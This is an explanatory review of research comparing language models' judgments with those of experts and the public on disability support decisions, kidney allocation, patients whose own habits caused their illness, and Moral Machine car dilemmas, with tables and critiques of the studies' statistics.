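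The students reacted more to a change of format. The researchers had two AI agents act out a conversation between doctor and patient, then had GPT-4 summarize the patient's replies. With these summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more than with the original cases and recommended about 20% fewer resources, while the models' average answers changed little. The students may have been responding to missing information, since the simulated patient gave one-sentence replies and only to the questions asked. The models also had less room to change because their answers were already so one-sided.

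### Who qualifies for a disability certificate

In Poland, local boards decide what support a disabled person can receive. Among other things, they decide whether the person needs constant or long-term care because of a significantly limited ability to live independently. If they decide that the person does, the family can receive substantial resources, for example when a parent has to stop working to provide care.

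Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, tested this with 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models from 2025 and 2026. The cases described fictional people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, and each case had two versions. In some pairs, one version put the person's difficulties first and the other spread them through the text. In the rest, the text was the same, but the person in the photograph looked distressed in one version and neutral or happy in the other. Each expert judged ten cases, and each model judged both versions of every case three times.

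Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models. Because the two studies used very different cases, the contrast with GPT-4's strong reaction to the order of symptoms is only weak evidence that newer models have overcome this bias. Wodziński and colleagues note that their changes may have been too subtle and that their samples were small.

The raters differed more in how often they granted support. The models did so in 3.57 cases on average. The paper does not state the total, but its test results fit sets of ten cases, the number each expert judged. How generous the models look depends on which experts they are compared with:

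| Human baseline | Cases granted support, out of ten | Models' difference |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 3.67 | −0.10 |
| Psychologists | 5.35 | −1.78 |
| All 35 experts | 4.49 | −0.92 |

The models' decisions match the physicians' almost exactly, but the models deny support to nearly two more people in every ten than the psychologists do. The average for all experts describes neither profession and would be different if the researchers had recruited more of one than the other.

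These differences are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the tests appear to count repeated answers from seven models as 42 separate raters. With only seven independent raters, the gap between models and psychologists might not be significant. The gap between the two professions has a p-value of 0.036, which would miss the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for multiple comparisons. A model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" could also affect its total.

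The interviews suggest that the professions differed because they understood the legal term "basic life needs" differently. Physicians and psychologists rated the people's level of functioning about equally, but most physicians took the term to mean physical self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking, while most psychologists included emotional needs, relationships and communication. Most of the models gave definitions like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication, but it did not grant support more often as a result.

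Wodziński and colleagues call the narrower definition reductionist and warn that it could deny help to people who can dress and feed themselves but struggle to communicate. The World Health Organization's framework for disability supports their concern, since it considers participation in social life as well as bodily functions. The Polish regulations, however, refer to an "impairment of bodily function", which gives the physicians' reading some basis. Without an agreed reference standard, the comparison can show that the models' judgments align with those of one profession, but not that this profession is wrong.

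The study also found no significant relation, among experts or models, between ratings of functioning and the number of people granted support. Wodziński and colleagues take this as a sign of inconsistent judgment, but the analysis seems to compare raters' totals, which could be unrelated even if every rater were consistent from case to case. For example, a strict rater might give low ratings and grant support only to people rated "significantly impaired", while a lenient one gives higher ratings and supports anyone rated "average" or below. The two judgments are also about different things, since a ten-year-old with severe dyslexia may function poorly at school without needing constant care.

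On a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one may be wrong, the models averaged 41 out of 45 and the experts 29. Higher scores were not associated with a closer match between ratings and decisions in either group. Cautious language was a poor guide to decisions, as it was when Wang and Redelmeier warned a model about bias.

Differences between groups of experts can be comparable in size to the effects being measured. In the 2018 experiment on stigmatizing notes, residents scored 3.4 points lower than medical students on the attitude scale, whichever version of the note they had read. The difference between the two versions was 4.8 points. A model's attitudes would therefore look harsher when compared only with students than when compared only with residents.

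For the Polish decisions, the best baseline would be the boards, which include educators and social workers as well as physicians and psychologists. Wodziński and colleagues suggest that boards may give less weight to opinions that differ from the physicians'. A board that asked one of these models for a second opinion would then probably get the physicians' view again.

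## Choosing which of two patients gets a kidney

People often disagree about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, whereas a patient with chest pain usually has a correct triage level. Researchers therefore compare models with people's preferences instead of a reference standard. A gap between two groups is not necessarily a fault, because favouring younger patients, for example, may express a considered view of fairness. A model can still show a larger or smaller gap than people do, or favour the opposite group.

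The main human answers come from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed American crowdworkers. Participants read that the patient who got the kidney would almost certainly have a successful operation, while the other would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. They judged 15 pairs of invented patients who differed in age, drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of dependent children. Sixty people had to pick one patient from each pair, and another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

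In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave 14 of these pairs to eight models from 2024 and early 2025. They used the same introduction and question order as for the people, who were crowdworkers rather than transplant surgeons, and kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation. They ran the whole series 60 times for each model at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the answers.

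### Age, drinking and dependents

In nine of the pairs, the patients differ in only one attribute, which is age in three pairs, drinking in three and number of dependents in three. All eight models favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did. Most models also favoured the patient with more dependents, as people did, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. The table shows how often three of the models chose the patient with fewer dependents.

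| Both patients | Dependents (A and B) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55, two drinks a day | 0 and 2 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Aged 32, two drinks a day | 1 and 2 | 82% | 77% | 0% |
| Aged 32, no drinks | 1 and 2 | 92% | 48% | 0% |

In all three pairs, the patient with fewer dependents is also Patient A, whom the prompt describes first, so Claude's answers could reflect a preference for the first patient. When the researchers described Patient B first, Claude's usual choice changed in 5 of the 14 pairs, and the number of dependents differed in all five. At a temperature of zero, it chose the patient with more dependents in seven runs out of ten for the first and third pairs in the table, but never for the second. This makes it doubtful that Claude 3.5 Haiku counted dependents against a patient. They may have mattered so little that the order of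 the patients determined the answer.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that most models reversed their answers to two pairs, one about drinking and one about dependents, at both higher and lower temperatures. More likely, two rows of the results are swapped, because exchanging them makes the answers closely match the original ones.

Whether a model ought to count dependents is a separate question. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Only 18 responses named dependents as something to consider, and 5 as something to ignore. For age, the numbers were 80 and 10, though the question had mentioned age as an example. People may favour a parent when a survey tells them how many children each patient has, without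 thinking that a policy should do the same.

### One trade-off between age, drinking and health

Freedman and colleagues asked another 289 people to choose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight profiles and 28 pairs, and every participant judged all 28. Dickerson and colleagues gave each model the same pairs 30 times.

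From the human answers, Freedman and colleagues estimated a score for each profile. The chance that a person chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is then

P(*i* over *j*) = score of *i* / (score of *i* + score of *j*).

A healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily has a score of 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who drinks lightly has a score of 0.070. The formula gives 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) = 0.60, so about 60% of people would choose the younger patient. If the younger patient has also had skin cancer, that patient's score falls to 0.036, and the share of people who would choose them falls to 34%.

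| Younger heavy drinker | Older light drinker | People choosing the younger | DeepSeek-V3's usual choice | Llama 3.3's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 60% | Younger | Older |
| Skin cancer in remission | Healthy | 34% | Younger | Older |
| Healthy | Skin cancer in remission | 81% | Younger | Older |

A history of cancer can change which patient people choose, but it doesn't change either model's usual choice. DeepSeek-V3 ranks patients by age and Llama 3.3 by drinking, and other attributes matter mainly when the patients are equal on that one. This is called a *lexicographic* ordering, after dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

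The models did not follow these rules perfectly. Their overall results imply that DeepSeek-V3 chose the younger patient in about 97% of the pairs that differed in age, compared with 84% for people. It chose the lighter drinker in 78% of the pairs that differed in drinking, the same as people. Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker more often than people did, in about 96% of pairs, and the younger patient slightly less often, in 77%.

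Dickerson and colleagues write that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro gave drinking priority over age, while people did the reverse. Their own rankings contradict this for the two DeepSeek models, which, like people, ranked the healthy young heavy drinker above the healthy old light drinker.

The models' priorities also depended on the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. When the researchers removed these, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3, faced with a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health, picked whoever was labeled "Patient A". Its apparent rule about drinking may have come partly from staying consistent with its earlier answers.

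### How a majority becomes unanimity

When people had to choose between the patients in the 14 pairs, 17.3% of their answers went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The human and model figures are not quite equivalent, because the researchers compared each model's answers with that model's own majority. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, departed from its own usual answer 6.2% of the time, but it may have disagreed with people more or less often than that.

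Language models answer other moral dilemmas with similar uniformity. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that four older models gave the same answer in all 100 runs for 52% of the conditions. The share was 64% for GPT-4o and 33% for Mistral Large.

Suppose a health service has to choose 1,000 times between a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker and a healthy 70-year-old light drinker. If a different member of the public makes each choice, about 600 kidneys go to the younger patients and 400 to the older ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. A model that always follows the majority gives all 1,000 to the younger patients, a gap of 100 points, yet it would get a perfect score on a test of agreement with the majority.

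If a majority share *p* of people favour one patient, the gap between the shares choosing each patient is 2*p* − 1. A model that always chooses the patient most people favour has a gap of 1, so it multiplies the human gap by 1 / (2*p* − 1). This factor is about 1.5 when 83% of people agree and 5 when 60% do, so it is largest where people are most divided.

Grading a model on how well it predicts individual people's choices can reward it for exaggerating their overall preference. If 60% of people choose the younger patient, a model that always chooses the younger patient will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the human split, choosing the younger patient at random in 60% of cases, will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

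Freedman and colleagues studied the effect of a consistent ranking by simulating a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade those donors' kidneys. Their algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the profile scores to break ties. It matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, so a slight preference applied every time had nearly the same effect as a strong one.

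Consistency has advantages, since a patient's chances should not depend on who happens to be on duty. But different models consistently make different choices, so a patient's chances would still depend on which model the hospital used. Given an 18-year-old with no dependents and a 32-year-old with two, neither of whom drank, DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old in all 60 runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in 97% of them.

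The human split is not necessarily the right target either, since some of it may come from people wavering rather than disagreeing with one another. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports from 20 interviews about kidney choices that people can change their minds and sometimes lack confidence in their decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that questions about single allocations confuse means with ends. It proposes asking people which long-run results they want, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or greater equity, then calculating which policy best achieves them.

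### The option to flip a coin

The comparisons so far used *forced choices*, questions that offer no neutral, equal or random option. People in the group that could flip a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. On one question, people who had to choose favoured one patient by 54 votes to 6, a gap of 80 percentage points. When a coin flip was available, 22 people chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped the coin, and the gap fell to 27 points.

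In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, many people who chose to flip a coin seem to have had a slight preference that they did not want to act on. In the group that could flip a coin, the favoured patients received 89% of the vote if the flips are ignored, and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. In the group that had to choose, they received 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to flip a coin would have chosen the favoured patient about 71% of the time when forced to decide.

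McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. The researchers tested several explanations for this indecision, including that the patients are too similar or that both are too deserving, and found that none fit everyone.

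The models seldom flipped the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues tried replacing the coin flip with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that more information was needed. The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. A model could still be consistently indecisive about a particular pair. Without memory of earlier questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped the coin every time for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking.

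The answer options therefore affect how much a model seems to amplify a human preference. A model that always chose the favoured patient in the 54-to-6 question would have a gap of 100 points in both formats. That gap is 20 points larger than the one for people who had to choose, but 73 points larger than the one for people who could flip a coin.

### Training models on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then tried *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples. They used a second survey by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each made 40 choices between randomly generated patients, and another 132 did the same with the option of a coin flip. For each version of the survey, they trained four models on every person's first 30 choices (3,960 in total) and tested how well the models predicted the remaining 10. For comparison, they fitted a decision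 tree, a simple statistical method that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions.

| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin, before | With coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance when there were two options. Afterwards, Qwen 3 14B predicted them about as well as the decision tree. The models also chose lighter drinkers more often, as people did, and flipped coins, which none had done before.

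However, the fine-tuned models often flipped coins in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues say the models made such errors because they could not learn nuanced preferences. But the training examples described only the patients, not the person choosing, so the models could not learn who tended to flip coins. If people flipped in 30% of cases, as in the first survey, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in 70% of its flips, so the fine-tuned models may have done little better than chance.

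The same limit applies to the choices between patients. Even the decision tree reached only 78% accuracy, and much of the remaining error probably comes from people disagreeing about similar cases. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that fine-tuning restored the variation found in human answers, since a model can score well by always giving the majority answer. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly train models to give varied answers.

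Including 20 of a participant's choices in the prompt did little to help models predict the other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added in a later version of the paper, improved from 58% to 64% accuracy, but GPT-4o fell from 61% to 57%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82%, so the examples contained enough information for much better predictions.

### Newer models

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that newer and larger models, including GPT-5.1, had stronger preferences in individual moral dilemmas than early ones such as a small version of Llama 2. It suggests that this may be because post-training on human preferences penalises non-committal answers.

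Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models on kidney cases in which one patient's behaviour may have contributed to the illness. Individual models still tended to repeat their usual answer, but they now mostly chose to allocate the kidney at random, the kind of option that earlier models had rarely chosen. The two studies also used different cases and wording, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the change.

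## Patients whose own behaviour made them ill

When two kidney patients differ only in that one used to drink, smoke or take drugs, people mostly favour the other patient, while the newer models usually choose at random. Doctors and philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, so it isn't obvious which approach is better.

The human answers come from two surveys of crowdworkers by Chan and colleagues (2024). In both, Patient A and Patient B need the same kidney, and B has a habit that can damage the kidneys. The patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year.

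In the responsibility survey, 188 people read that A had received the kidney because of B's habit, which was heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or an unhealthy diet. They rated how responsible B was for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not being selected. The three ratings can differ, since someone may be responsible for smoking but not for a disease they could not have foreseen. Each person judged every habit twice, once where B had stopped after the diagnosis and once where B had continued.

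In the allocation survey, 445 people decided whether the kidney should go to A, to B, or to one of them at random. Here B had stopped the habit in every version, and B's doctor thought a relapse unlikely and expected B to recover as well and live as long as A. This was meant to leave B's past behaviour as the only reason to prefer A. People also rated how responsible and how much at fault B was, and whether it would be unfair to decide based on the habit. About a third of them read that both patients had known the risk to their kidneys, a third that the patients had not known but could easily have found out, and a third that the patients had not known and had no easy way to find out.

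Hosseini and colleagues gave closely adapted versions of both surveys to 12 models released between December 2024 and spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran seven models both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations in total. Each configuration completed ten separate sessions per condition, and its earlier answers stayed in context within each session.

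### Agreement about responsibility, disagreement about the kidney

In the responsibility survey, the average score for the habit was 4.43 out of 5 from the models and 4.42 from people. The models that reasoned before answering also matched people on the other two questions, while the other models rated B slightly less responsible than people did.

| B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
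|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not being selected | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

People and models also responded similarly when B had given up the habit. Ratings of B's responsibility for not being selected fell by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models, but ratings of B's responsibility for the habit itself hardly changed.

People chose A far more often than the models did. They gave the kidney to A in 67.6% of their answers and to B in 3.2%, and chose a random draw in the rest. Models with reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%, and nearly all their other answers were for a random draw. If a hospital asked a different survey participant each time, A would get the kidney in about 82 of every 100 cases, assuming A won half of the random draws. With a typical reasoning model, A would get it in about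 55.

On average, the models favoured patient A over patient B by much less than humans did. Llama 4 Scout favoured A by more than humans did, because it almost always chose A and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time, which is hard to defend on any view of fairness.

Hosseini and colleagues call this the judgment-consequence gap, meaning that models agree with people about who is responsible but do not allocate accordingly. However, the nearly identical scores come from the responsibility survey, while the allocations come from a separate survey in which models and people often disagreed about responsibility too. The table shows the average ratings from the allocation survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

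| Statement | People, risk known | Models, risk known | People, no easy way to know | Models, no easy way to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 6.38 | 5.93 | 3.87 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.39 | 5.07 | 4.98 | 2.08 |
| Missing out is B's own fault | 5.17 | 3.82 | 4.57 | 1.45 |
| Deciding by the habit is unfair | 3.81 | 5.30 | 3.96 | 6.21 |

The best evidence for the gap comes from the cases where the patients knew the risk. In those cases, models held B about as responsible for the habit and the illness as people did. But people gave A the kidney 71% of the time, while even the models without reasoning did so only 37.4% of the time. When B had no easy way to know the risk, the models hardly blamed B for the illness, so a random choice was consistent with their judgment.

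Hosseini and colleagues also report that models resist the word "fault" much more than the word "responsible", while people do not. But the two words appear in different surveys, with different facts and scales. The averages can be compared as percentages of their scales, using only cases where B had stopped the habit. Models then scored 48% for B being responsible for not being selected, and 47% for it being B's fault when B knew the risk. People scored 54% and 70%. The models' overall fault score is low mainly because of the cases where B could not easily have known the risk, so the wording may have had little effect on the models.

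### What the patient could have known

What B could have known affected the models' choices much more than people's. Among models without reasoning, the share choosing A fell from 37.4% when B knew the risk to 12.6% when B had no easy way to find out. Among people, it fell from 71% to 62%. (An appendix gives 30.6% and 10.3% for the models, probably because it sorts the configurations differently, but the proportional fall is the same.)

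Hosseini and colleagues describe people as largely indifferent to whether patients' own behaviour made them ill, but Chan and colleagues found that this information significantly affected both people's allocations and their judgments of fault. The models therefore amplify a human tendency, with a drop of about 25 percentage points compared with 9 for people.

The format may have contributed to this. Each person read about only one level of patient knowledge, whereas each model received all the levels in the same conversation, which makes the contrast more noticeable. The models still held uninformed patients much less responsible when the researchers asked each question in a new conversation.

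Hosseini and colleagues added cases in which someone had told B that the habit was safe. The models treated B much like a patient who had no access to the facts, whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system. No human participants judged these cases, so we don't know whether people would be as forgiving.

### More reasoning and other illnesses

Turning on extended reasoning raised the models' ratings of B's responsibility by 0.36 points for the kidney failure and by 0.56 points for not being selected. It also raised the share of random allocations from 81.5% to 88.0%. The models' judgments of responsibility moved closer to people's while their decisions moved further from people's, which is why Hosseini and colleagues say that reasoning widens the gap.

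Most of the change in allocations came from two of the seven models. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of choices for A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time with or without reasoning, so their shares could not fall much.

The researchers also examined the reasoning or explanations that five models wrote before answering. In 279 answers, a model rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The models clearly had not overlooked B's responsibility, but their written reasons did not necessarily produce their choices, and the researchers sorted the texts with a fairly crude keyword search.

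The models also mostly opted for a random choice when the patients needed a lung cancer drug or a hip replacement and B was a smoker. They chose the non-smoker 12% of the time for the drug and 23% for the hip replacement, compared with 16% for a kidney. These results show that the models' behaviour extends beyond kidneys, but without human answers to these versions, they can't show whether it differs from people's.

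A few models account for the higher figure for hips. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer, but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. In the hip case, smoking had not caused the arthritis, but it made infection and slow healing after surgery more likely. The model may have been responding to this medical risk rather than blaming the smoker.

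### The case that models have dropped a prejudice

Medical ethics gives the models considerable support. Under the American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), doctors should support policies that allocate care by medical need and likely benefit, not by social worth or a patient's contribution to their illness. Since A and B have the same need and prospects, this standard gives no reason to prefer A.

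The human answers also fit poorly with the theory that would best justify them. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that people are usually thought to be responsible for an illness only if they knew their behaviour could cause it and could control that behaviour. Yet 62% of the human answers still favoured A when B had no easy way to know. Most of the preference for A therefore did not depend on whether B could easily have known the risk.

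Dislike of drinkers, smokers and drug users may explain part of it. *Allocation of transplantable organs* (Ubel, Jepson and colleagues, 2001) considers three reasons why people might give patients with alcoholic cirrhosis lower priority: they hold the patients responsible, expect the transplant to go badly, or think the patients unworthy because of socially undesirable behaviour. The allocation survey ruled out a worse prognosis, at least for participants who believed B's doctor, and the lack of warning weakens the case for holding the patient responsible.

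Some evidence goes against this explanation, though. People chose A about as often when B had smoked (66%) as when B had abused drugs (71%), although many would disapprove more strongly of drug abuse. Respondents may also have thought that B should have known the habit was generally unhealthy, since the survey said only that B did not know about the risk to the kidneys.

Doctors would find responsibility hard to judge even if it mattered in principle. Addiction can make drinking less voluntary, and genes can affect who becomes ill. *Ethics of making patients responsible* adds that doctors can ask patients to take responsibility for a task, such as following a recommendation, without blaming them if they fail. Giving lower priority to patients who caused their own illness would require doctors to assign blame, which conflicts with their relationship with those patients. The models' answers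 similarly recognise B's responsibility without penalising B for it.

### The case that models have replaced a judgment with a rule

The main philosophical defence of the human answer is *luck egalitarianism*, which holds that inequalities due purely to luck are unjust, while those that reflect responsible choices can be justified (Shaw, *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*). One of the two patients has to go without the kidney, and B knowingly took a risk that A avoided.

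Hospitals can adopt this position without turning drinkers away. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* (Hu and Primc, 2023) examines a compromise in which responsibility matters only when patients' claims to a liver are otherwise equal. The allocation survey describes such a tie. If B's responsibility has any moral weight, it should break the tie in A's favour. A lottery is the right answer only if responsibility should count for nothing, or if nobody can assess it reliably. The models' answers describe B as responsible, but this has no effect on their choice.

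*From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility* discusses the objection that such policies too readily abandon people who are very badly off. That objection has less force here, because a coin flip would also leave one of the two patients just as badly off. Chan and colleagues also argue that choosing A does not punish B, because B would get the kidney if nobody else needed it. They suggest that a widely known rule might discourage unhealthy habits, but Friesen (2016), in *Personal Responsibility Within Health Policy*, calls such policies both ineffective and unethical.

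However, a tiebreaker can have large effects if a system always applies it, as in the kidney exchange that Freedman and colleagues simulated.

Crowdworkers are not the only people who support giving such patients lower priority. *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) discusses an argument by Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler that it may be fair to give people with alcohol-related liver failure lower priority. The stakes are even higher for livers than for kidneys, because there is no equivalent of dialysis to keep patients alive while they wait.

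The survey answers may not represent a considered public view. In *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, a focus group study, no topic caused more moral discomfort than whether patients were at fault. Some participants wanted to take drinking or smoking into account, partly because they expected worse results after a transplant. Others asked how anyone could tell who was accountable, or wanted patients to have a second chance. Interviewees in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* were similarly divided. Chan and colleagues' participants were, on average, close to neutral about whether deciding by B's habit would be unfair, even though most chose A.

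The argument that models have dropped a prejudice is therefore strongest when B could not have known the risk. When B did know, the models and the people disagree on a question that also divides ethicists. A middle position, which neither the people nor the models could choose, is a weighted lottery that gives A the better chance without ruling B out.

*An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* surveyed doctors on a similar choice, between a patient with alcoholic cirrhosis who had been sober for a year and one whose liver disease had another cause. The doctors' answers would be a useful second baseline, because models could be asked the same question.

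### Why earlier models rarely flipped a coin

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that models rarely flip a coin between kidney patients. The two studies had only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, so differences between older and newer models could explain much of the conflict.

The wording of the random option explains little of how often models choose it. Hosseini and colleagues tested four wordings on five models. The models chose "decide randomly" 79% of the time, "leave it to chance" 78% and "flip a coin" 74%. They chose even "decline to choose", which does not guarantee the patients an equal chance, 59% of the time. Llama 3.3 was the most sensitive to the wording.

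Hosseini and colleagues think the main reason is that patients in the earlier study differed in characteristics such as age, which many people accept as a reason to prefer one patient over another, whereas those in the newer study differed only in how much they were to blame for their illness. This can't be the full explanation, because the patients in three of the earlier pairs differed only in how much they drank, and the models still usually chose the lighter drinker.

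Information about the patients' prospects may explain the results for those pairs. The earlier descriptions did not say whether the heavier drinker had stopped or would recover equally well, so a model could have taken drinking as a sign of a worse outcome. In the newer study, B's doctor ruled out a worse outcome.

The older models sometimes gave past misconduct a lot of weight. In a separate set of cases with no random option, Dickerson and colleagues found that a patient's serious crimes often decided the models' choices regardless of drinking or having children to support, whereas people weighed these factors against each other. Crime differs from smoking, but this result makes it doubtful that models have always ignored blame.

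In both studies, the models' earlier answers in a conversation also affected their later ones. When Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair separately, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 always flipped the coin for one of the pairs that differed only in drinking. In the newer study, asking each question separately instead reduced the share of random choices, from 83% to 64%. Within a conversation, models seem to have stuck with either picking patients or choosing at random. With separate questions, the two studies' results are therefore somewhat closer, though 64% is still more than twice the human rate of 29%.

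Researchers could test these explanations by giving current models the earlier pairs of patients who differ only in drinking, with and without a doctor's assurance that both patients have the same prospects.

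## Whom a self-driving car should spare

The kidney surveys had a few hundred participants at most. The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that opened in June 2016, recorded how far more people choose between lives. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories.

In each session, a visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they thought was better and could not leave the choice to chance. The dilemmas varied in nine attributes: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether a group was in the car or on the crossing, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare a group.

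Visitors' strongest preferences were to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But they were volunteers who had come across the site and were not typical of the world's population. Of those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The dilemmas also assume that it is certain who will die.

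Preferences differed between countries, which fell into three clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, visitors favoured the young much less than elsewhere. In the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, they favoured the young much more, and also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. A model that matched the world average for age would therefore favour the young more than visitors from the Eastern cluster did, and less than those from the Southern cluster did.

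### How to calculate the effect of one attribute

Awad and colleagues summarise each preference as an *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. This is how much changing one attribute shifts the probability of being chosen, averaged over all other attributes. Suppose a younger group always faces an older one, and one group is in the car while the other is on the crossing. In invented figures:

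| Dilemma | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|
| Younger on the crossing, older in the car | 80% | 20% |
| Younger in the car, older on the crossing | 60% | 40% |

If both dilemmas are equally common, people spare the younger group (80 + 60) / 2 = 70% of the time and the older group 30% of the time, so the AMCE for being young is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In the same table, people spare the group on the crossing (80 + 40) / 2 = 60% of the time and the group in the car 40% of the time, so the AMCE for being a pedestrian is 0.20.

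The calculation depends on a balanced set of dilemmas. If three quarters of them put the younger group on the crossing, people would spare the younger group 75% of the time, and the simple difference would rise to 0.50 even though nobody's opinion had changed. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the dilemmas or giving the rarer ones more weight.

In the real data, the AMCE for age is 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survives, visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of the dilemmas and the older group in 25.5%, by the same arithmetic as for the kidney patients. Awad and colleagues note that the AMCEs for most attributes would be about half as large if they had included many dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men. A comparison with models therefore needs to use the same mix of dilemmas.

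### Fifty-two older models

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave written versions of these dilemmas to 52 models. The models were all released by the end of 2024 and are now of historical interest. Most judged 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas, answering "Case 1" or "Case 2" each time. The table compares their AMCEs with people's. A negative figure means the model favoured the opposite group.

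| Preference for sparing | People | Examples of models that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Stronger in GPT-4 (above 0.9) and Claude 3 Opus (0.9), weaker in GPT-3.5 (0.2) |
| Younger over older people | 0.5 | Weaker in GPT-4o (0.2) and GPT-3.5 (about 0) |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.4 | Stronger in GPT-4o (0.8), absent in GPT-3.5 (about 0) |
| Higher over lower status | 0.3 | Reversed in Claude 3 Opus (−0.3) |
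| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | Reversed in Claude 3 Opus (−0.5), Gemini 1.5 (−0.3) and GPT-4o (−0.1) |
| Women over men | 0.1 | Stronger in Claude 3 Opus (0.7) and GPT-4 (0.4), reversed in Vicuna 13B (−0.2) |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | Stronger in GPT-4o (above 0.5), reversed in Claude 3 Opus (−0.4) |

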